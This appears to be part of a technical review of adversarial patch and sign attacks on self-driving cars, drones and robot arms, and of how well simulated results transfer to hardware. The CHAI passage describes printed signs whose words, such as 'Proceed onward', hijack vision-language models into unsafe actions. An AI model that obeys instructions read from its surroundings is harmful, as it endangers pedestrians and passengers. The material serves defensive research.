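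Two related defences are at an earlier stage. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera image with the arm's internal position readings, which a patch cannot change. Under three attacks in LIBERO, it raised success rates from 0–7% to 42–73%. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) checks for signs of an attack inside the model and, only when it finds them, weakens an internal feature linked to the attack. This reduced performance on clean inputs less than weakening the feature all the time. It has not yet been tested on unfamiliar attacks or real robots.

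### Printed words that act as commands

A model that can read can also be attacked with written text. In *CHAI*, short for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI", Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put readable signs in front of drones and vehicles. These systems use a general vision-language model to choose an action in words, such as "brake", which other software then carries out. The attacker knows the model's task and written instructions but needs no access to its weights.

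The choice of words is not enough by itself. A sign with the word "Proceed" failed to move a car that had stopped for pedestrians, but the same word in different colours succeeded. The researchers therefore used a language model to suggest phrases and an automatic search to choose the phrase and colours together. They optimised each sign on one set of images and then tested it on new ones:

| System | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, without → with the sign | InternVL2.5, without → with the sign |
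|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that needs an emergency landing site | Land on a crowded roof | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| CloudTrack, which finds a described car from a drone | Follow the wrong car | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| DriveLM, a driving program | Choose a dangerous manoeuvre instead of braking | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |

The percentages are component-level results that show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. With InternVL2.5, DriveLM gave the dangerous answer for a third of the images even without an attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones need their own tests.

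The landing attack also worked in closed loop, succeeding in 92% of cases in the drone simulator AirSim, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. In the physical test, Burbano and colleagues put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle whose model determined whether it continued or stopped. The attack succeeded in at least 87% of cases in the best condition. The Decoder reports that the model identified the obstacle and the collision risk, but still treated driving on as safe because of the words "Proceed onward".

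Unlike a detector that misses a pedestrian, the model had already recognised the danger, and the sign was a real object, so neither a better detector nor a LiDAR check would have helped.

### Why patch detectors may miss lettering

Patch defences such as LGS and Jedi look for unusual textures, so they can miss a CHAI sign, which can have plain letters on a plain background like a harmless sign. Only the meaning of its words is hostile, and these defences do not process meaning. Han and colleagues show that pictures can also escape notice. Their natural-looking patches, produced with an image generator, made OpenVLA fail 86% of simulated tasks even though the attacker could observe only the robot's movements.

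Masking is more promising in principle, because a certified defence works against any patch within its size limit, including one that contains words. But a car has to obey some signs. If a genuine "Road closed" sign is the only evidence that the road is closed, a defence that stops any small region from changing the decision will also make the car ignore that sign.

Burbano and colleagues propose defences but do not test any. The Decoder lists three of their ideas:

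- **Filter the text.** A separate program finds the words in the image and checks them before the model responds. It could compare a supposed traffic sign with a map and a list of official signs. This would catch "Proceed onward" but perhaps not "Turn left", which also appears on real signs.
- **Train the model not to obey.** The model would learn to treat words in the scene as information, not as instructions. The Decoder adds a reason for caution: OpenAI has conceded that attacks with hidden instructions can probably never be ruled out completely.
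- **Authenticate commands.** A drone could accept orders only through a protected radio link to its operator, so a poster could no longer tell it to land. However, this would not protect CloudTrack, which followed a civilian car with the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on it. Those words are false evidence, not an order.

A designer could also apply a fixed rule to the model's output, similar to the GPS rule in the driving programs. The rule could, for example, stop the drone from landing wherever a separate detector finds people, whatever the model's output. An attacker would then have to defeat the detector as well.

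## How far simulated results hold on real hardware

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a test's result in simulation and its result on hardware. Someone who claims that a simulated result "transfers" to the road may mean that the same failures occur there, that defences keep the same ranking, or that the failure rates match, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

If an attack causes the same failures in simulation and on real hardware, that is enough to show that it is a real threat. To choose between two defences, a developer needs them to rank in the same order in both settings. The example specification for the stop-sign car limits violations to 1%, so a simulation can show that the car meets it only if the simulated violation rate matches the rate on hardware.

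Simulation can rank defences correctly even when its violation rates are far from those on real hardware. If two defences have violation rates of 5% and 15% in simulation and 20% and 40% on the road, the first is better in both settings. Even when the rates match, the failures may occur in different scenarios. For example, 10 of 100 scenarios could fail in simulation and a different 10 on a test track.

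### Twenty drives past a printed stop sign

Shen and colleagues compared results from their platform, PASS, with tests on a real road. They printed the ShapeShifter pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign on a dead-end road and drove towards the sign 20 times at 10 mph, starting 91 metres away. They varied the sign's position and filmed each approach with a phone on the windscreen. They then ran the detector on the videos and compared its confidence in each frame with its confidence during one simulated approach on a similar road.

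The correlation between simulated and real confidence averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Shen and colleagues conclude that the simulator is accurate enough for studying this type of attack.

A correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but not whether they have the same level. The numbers below are invented:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
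|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated confidence | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Real confidence | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but at the 0.3 detection threshold used in the ShapeShifter tests, the detector misses the simulated sign in all five frames and detects the real one in four. A detector's confidence also tends to rise as a car approaches any sign, so confidence scores from two approaches to a sign can correlate for reasons unrelated to the attack. Comparing the simulated attack with real drives past an unaltered sign would have shown how much of the 0.75 correlation comes from this trend.

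The simulated reproduction of ShapeShifter gives more direct evidence that the same failures occur in simulation and in physical tests, because its results matched the original physical test at 14 of the 15 sign positions. At the other position, 25 feet straight ahead, the attack worked only in simulation.

Both comparisons cover only the detector. The phone on the windscreen did not control the brakes, so the drives could not show whether the car would have crossed the stop line. They also included no defence.

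### Three printed signs for PARAPET

Molina-Markham and colleagues did include a defence in their tests with PARAPET, where a low score means the attack succeeded. They chose three signs from the simulated results, one with a low score, one with an average score and one with a high score. They printed the signs to scale and tested them with a real vehicle in a car park at midday. The scores differed from those in simulation, with one sign scoring 0.68 in simulation and 0.82 on the vehicle, but the signs ranked in the same order. The researchers suggest that errors in positioning and printing the signs may have caused the differences.

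Three signs can be ranked in six ways, so the result had a one in six chance of occurring by luck. More importantly, it ranks attacks against only one defence. The researchers compared that defence with a trivial one that never raises an alert, but only in simulation. Since neither defence does more than raise alerts, the researchers could have scored both on the same recordings from the vehicle.

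The search had also found no sign that defeated the defence, so the printed signs cannot show whether an attack that works in simulation would work on the road.

### A model car and its simulated twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made the most detailed comparison of complete drives in *Mind the Gap!* They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model car, on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They built a copy of the track in a simulator and matched the camera, steering range and frame rate. Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered the car in both environments.

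The attack added one fixed pattern to the camera images to push the steering left or right. Each network drove 12 laps under attack in simulation and 12 on the real track.

| Network | Simulated laps without a failure | Real laps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Epoch | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Total | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The paper reports that the attacks were less successful in the real world, and its tables support this. Of the 36 matched pairs of laps, 20 had equally severe outcomes, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse on the real track. Some of the percentages for Epoch do not match the counts beside them, but the totals are correct.

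The car failed in 32 simulated laps but only 22 real ones, so the failure rates did not match. All 22 real failures had also occurred in simulation, and Chauffeur accounted for eight of the ten laps that failed only there. Chauffeur resisted the attack best and DAVE-2 worst in both environments, but with only three networks, that agreement could again be luck.

Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images weaken the attack. But they trained each network twice, once on simulated laps and once on real laps, so the real car ran different weights from the simulated car and faced a different attack pattern. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the images. Training several networks in each environment would show how much results vary from one set of weights to another.

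The pattern was also digital in both environments, so the experiment leaves out the effects of printing, a lens and changing light. It therefore measures only part of the gap between simulation and real hardware for a printed patch.

Ordinary disturbances, unlike the attacks, caused more failures on the real car than in simulation. The researchers applied 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. The car left the track without recovering in 152 of 285 simulated laps and 191 of 285 real ones. For changes in brightness and contrast, this happened in 21 of 45 simulated laps and 36 of 45 real ones. A simulator may therefore exaggerate the effect of attacks while underestimating the disturbances that cause problems in normal driving.

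Simulated and real drives differed even when undisturbed. The distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but those of the car's position on the track were not, so agreement at the component level did not guarantee agreement at the system level. The real car took a less smooth path, perhaps because its images were noisier and its mechanical parts responded with a delay.

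Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks reliably in simulation alone. This is reasonable for a cautious estimate of whether an attack works, but it doesn't extend to defences, which the study did not test. A defence that prevented only the ten simulated failures that never occurred on the real track would look useful in simulation but prevent no failures on the real car.

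### Patches for robot arms

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results for "physical" patches than for simulated ones. The researchers optimised the "physical" patches on videos of real robots, but measured their effect in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks. The table shows the average success rate for models that the attacker had no access to.

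| Model under attack | No patch | Patch from simulated video | Patch from real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per task group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

These figures measure transfer from real images to a simulator, the reverse of what a developer usually needs. The researchers also optimised the two patches on differently trained versions of OpenVLA, which may explain part of the difference. For π0, the patch from real video was slightly more effective, but with 400 runs each, the difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance.

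Lu, Yu and colleagues give two explanations for the weaker transfer. First, real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and distortion, so it is harder to find one pattern that works in all of them. Second, on a real robot, motion-smoothing software and what they call mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for wrong decisions. The second explanation cannot account for the results in the table, because those runs did not use a real arm. It may well matter on hardware, and a tester could measure the effect by comparing the movements the model commands with those the arm makes.

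In a separate trial with a real arm, the patch made each of three tasks fail in all three attempts. Nine failures out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 72%, so the trial supports the claim that the same failures occur but gives little information about their rates. A patch can also be effective on a real arm, as the drop from 72% to 12% in the earlier bottle task shows.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) provides similar evidence from a small set of driving tests. Its patches steered a physical vehicle left, straight on and right as planned in both test environments. The attackers varied brightness, contrast, size and blur during optimisation. They displayed the patches on a phone screen, which produces its own light, so the result doesn't cover the colour shifts and glare of printed paper.

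### Defences tested on both sides

Few studies have tested a defence both in simulation and on hardware. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested their attack on cruise control in a real vehicle, but they tested emergency braking and driver reactions in a simulator. University of Florida researchers tested stereo defences in both settings but did not publish rates, and the CertVLA trial on a real robot arm was too small to show a benefit.

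SpecGuard has the closest match between simulated and real results, with at least 90% of missions recovered in simulation and on both real vehicles. Each real vehicle ran only 20 missions, so the true rate behind the drone's 90% could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The false sensor values also came from software rather than a physical attack, so the match covers only the vehicles' response to those values.

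The best evidence on whether the ranking of defences holds in the physical world comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested detectors on still photographs of printed patches. Most of the defences that did well in digital tests also did well on the photographs, but PAD did not. None of the studies described here compared several defences in closed loop both in simulation and on hardware.

| Study | Same failures? | Same ranking? | Same rates? |
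|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Detector agreed at 14 of 15 positions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Molina-Markham and colleagues | Not tested, as no attack succeeded | Yes, for three attacks | Scores differed |
| Stocco and colleagues | 22 of 32 simulated failures recurred | Yes, for three undefended networks | No |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | Yes, in nine real runs | Not tested | Not tested |
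| Dash and colleagues (SpecGuard) | Not compared mission by mission | Not tested on hardware | Roughly, in 40 real missions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not compared image by image | Mostly, for defences on still images | Not tested |

### How a simulator can flatter a defence

A simulator that exaggerates an attack makes a defence look more necessary than it is. One that leaves out glare, delay or sensor noise hides the defence's false alarms and the attacks it misses. Both errors can occur in the same test, as in this invented example:

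| | Simulation | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Violations under attack, no defence | 60% | 20% |
| Violations under attack, with defence | 3% | 8% |
| Needless stops per 1,000 km, with defence | 0.2 | 5 |

The defence prevents violations in 57% of approaches in simulation but only 12% on the road. It almost never stops the car needlessly in simulation but exceeds the limit for needless stops on the road, so a developer who saw only the simulation results would be misled into installing it.

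Exaggerating an attack in simulation can also make it look easier to detect than it is. A vivid simulated patch may trigger an alarm every time, while a faded printed copy may fail to trigger it but still hide the sign in some frames.

Simulators can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Without a correction for the bleaching effect of CARLA's light, an attack may look harmless and a useful defence unnecessary. Wong and colleagues' corrections for light and camera resolution fit only the simulator, so anyone who prints the same pattern needs new corrections for the printer, the paper and the real camera.

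The detector may also perform differently in simulation even without an attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that publicly available versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed poorly on CARLA images because the images differ from real ones. If a detector misses a simulated sign with no patch but would detect the same sign on the road, the simulator causes some of the failures blamed on a patch.

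Driving programs trained in CARLA can come to depend on patterns specific to the simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned programs on pairs of CARLA routes that differed in one respect, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. In one scenario, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. The four programs studied most closely had handled the matching ordinary routes almost perfectly, but all four failed this scenario, including one with LiDAR.

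Gerstenecker and colleagues give a reason to test a defence on more than one driving program, because a program that has memorised CARLA's obstacles may fail or succeed for reasons that do not exist on the road. They do not claim that their results transfer directly to real driving.

### From calibration to a closed course

A developer can narrow the gap between simulated and real results in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest. Each stage needs a rule for when to continue and when to go back, and the developer should set the tolerances before seeing the results. The tolerances below are illustrative.

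| Stage | What the tester measures | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Printed colours, exposure, LiDAR points and sensor noise | A sign not used for the calibration looks the same to both sets of sensors, within 10% | Correct the sensor models |
| Track, with a human driver | Misses and alarms at each distance for clean, harmless and attacked signs | The attack misleads the real detector, and false alarms are within the limit | Improve the attack or the alarm rule |
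| Replay in simulation | Violations when the simulator uses the recorded misses and alarms | The car meets the pass criterion | Change the defence and repeat the track test |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delay and lost images on the car's own computer | 99.9% of images meet the delay limit | Make the defence faster |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real braking in response to a simulated sign | The car stops within 0.5 metres of the predicted point | Correct the vehicle model and repeat the replay |
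| Closed course | The complete car with a printed sign, at gradually higher speeds | No violation occurs in the planned runs | Stop, find the cause and return to the stage that should have revealed it |

The simulator should replay whole recorded sequences, because deleting detections at random, as Wang and colleagues did, breaks up long runs of misses. Replaying the drives past clean signs also helps, because it reveals simulator errors unrelated to the attack.

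In the two intermediate hardware stages, which Liu and colleagues' MetAdv also supports, testers can find slow software and late braking before anyone drives towards a sign that the car may ignore. Tests on the closed course then need a safety driver, an empty run-off area and dummies in place of pedestrians. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested their shirt attack only in simulation because a physical trial would have been expensive and possibly dangerous for the people wearing the shirts.

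Hardware time is scarce, so the developer also has to choose which simulated successes to repeat on the real car. Stocco and colleagues used the network's uncertainty to choose. They ran each image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the steering varied. Of 86 tests that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty would have skipped 44 of the 86 tests and missed 4 of the 25 failures.

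The paper describes this loss as 5%, which is its share of all 86 tests, but it is 16% of the real failures. The second figure matters more for a safety test, so a tester should also test a random sample of the low-uncertainty cases.

### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. The stop-sign car approaches at 30 mph, and the stop line is level with the sign. The car uses the earlier check, which restores a lost sign if the LiDAR still measures a flat plate there, and in this version the check needs at least 10 laser points. In the first simulation, an attack causes violations in 60% of approaches without the check and in none with it.

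**Calibration.** At 30 metres, the simulated sign returns 25 laser points. The real one returns 16 on a dry day and 6 in rain. The number of points grows with the inverse square of the distance, so in rain the check does not reach 10 points until

$$30 \times \sqrt{6/10} \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

from the sign. The car needs 26.4 metres to stop comfortably, so it would stop about 3 metres beyond the line. The simulator had hidden a missed attack. The developer lowers the threshold to 5 points, which the check reaches at about 33 metres.

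On the track, a person drives past the printed sign 40 times. The detector misses it in 70% of frames, compared with 90% in simulation, and the check responds in time on every approach. In recordings of ordinary driving, the detector sometimes mistakes a red advertising board for a stop sign and then corrects itself, but the check finds a flat plate and restores the false sign. This would cause three needless stops in 400 kilometres, but the specification allows only one in 1,000.

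The developer therefore lets the check restore a sign only where the map shows a junction. No needless stops occur in another 3,000 kilometres of recordings, but the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 kilometres, at 95% confidence.

When the recorded misses are replayed in simulation, the car crosses the line in 10 of 40 approaches without the check and in none with it. The attack still works, but it is much weaker than it appeared in the first simulation.

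The check took 9 milliseconds on a workstation, but in hardware-in-the-loop testing it takes 26 on the car's computer, above the limit of 20. The developer restricts the check to LiDAR points near the expected sign, which cuts the time to 14 milliseconds.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command. The car travels 4 metres in that time and crosses the line even when the sign is clean, so the planner now has to start braking at about 30 metres. In rain, the check restores the sign at 33 metres, which leaves a margin of only about 0.2 seconds. The developer corrects the simulated brakes and repeats the replay.

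On the closed course, the car makes 30 approaches at each of six speeds and never crosses the line. These results are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 9.5% at any one speed. The specification requires a rate below 1%, and showing that takes 299 approaches at each speed without a violation. The developer can either drive them all or run most of them in simulation.

The second option depends on matching rates, and zero violations in both simulation and real tests are weak evidence of a match. The undefended car is a better check because it fails often enough to count. If its simulated violation rate is 25%, about 72 real approaches are enough to estimate the true rate to within 10 percentage points. A match would make the simulator more believable, but the defence could still have errors that runs without it don't reveal.

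### Vehicle-approval rules

Manufacturers also have to justify their simulations to the authorities that approve vehicles. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated driving systems, as adopted in 2022, accepts simulation as evidence for approval if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their models and code are correct, what skills their users need, and whether they suit the intended purpose. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, contains similar principles.

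These requirements concern simulation in general and do not prescribe a test with adversarial patches. A manufacturer could validate a simulator with ordinary braking and lane-keeping tests, and the simulator might still reproduce a printed pattern badly.

Deliberate attacks fall under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess threats, protect the vehicle and test whether the protection works. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The list does not include stickers on road signs, but manufacturers must also consider relevant risks outside it.

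The regulation may or may not cover a sticker on a road sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical or electronic components from cyber threats, and a road sign is not such a component. A manufacturer that treats patches as a relevant risk could connect the two sets of rules by including printed patches in the physical tests used to validate the simulator, and running those tests with and without the defence.
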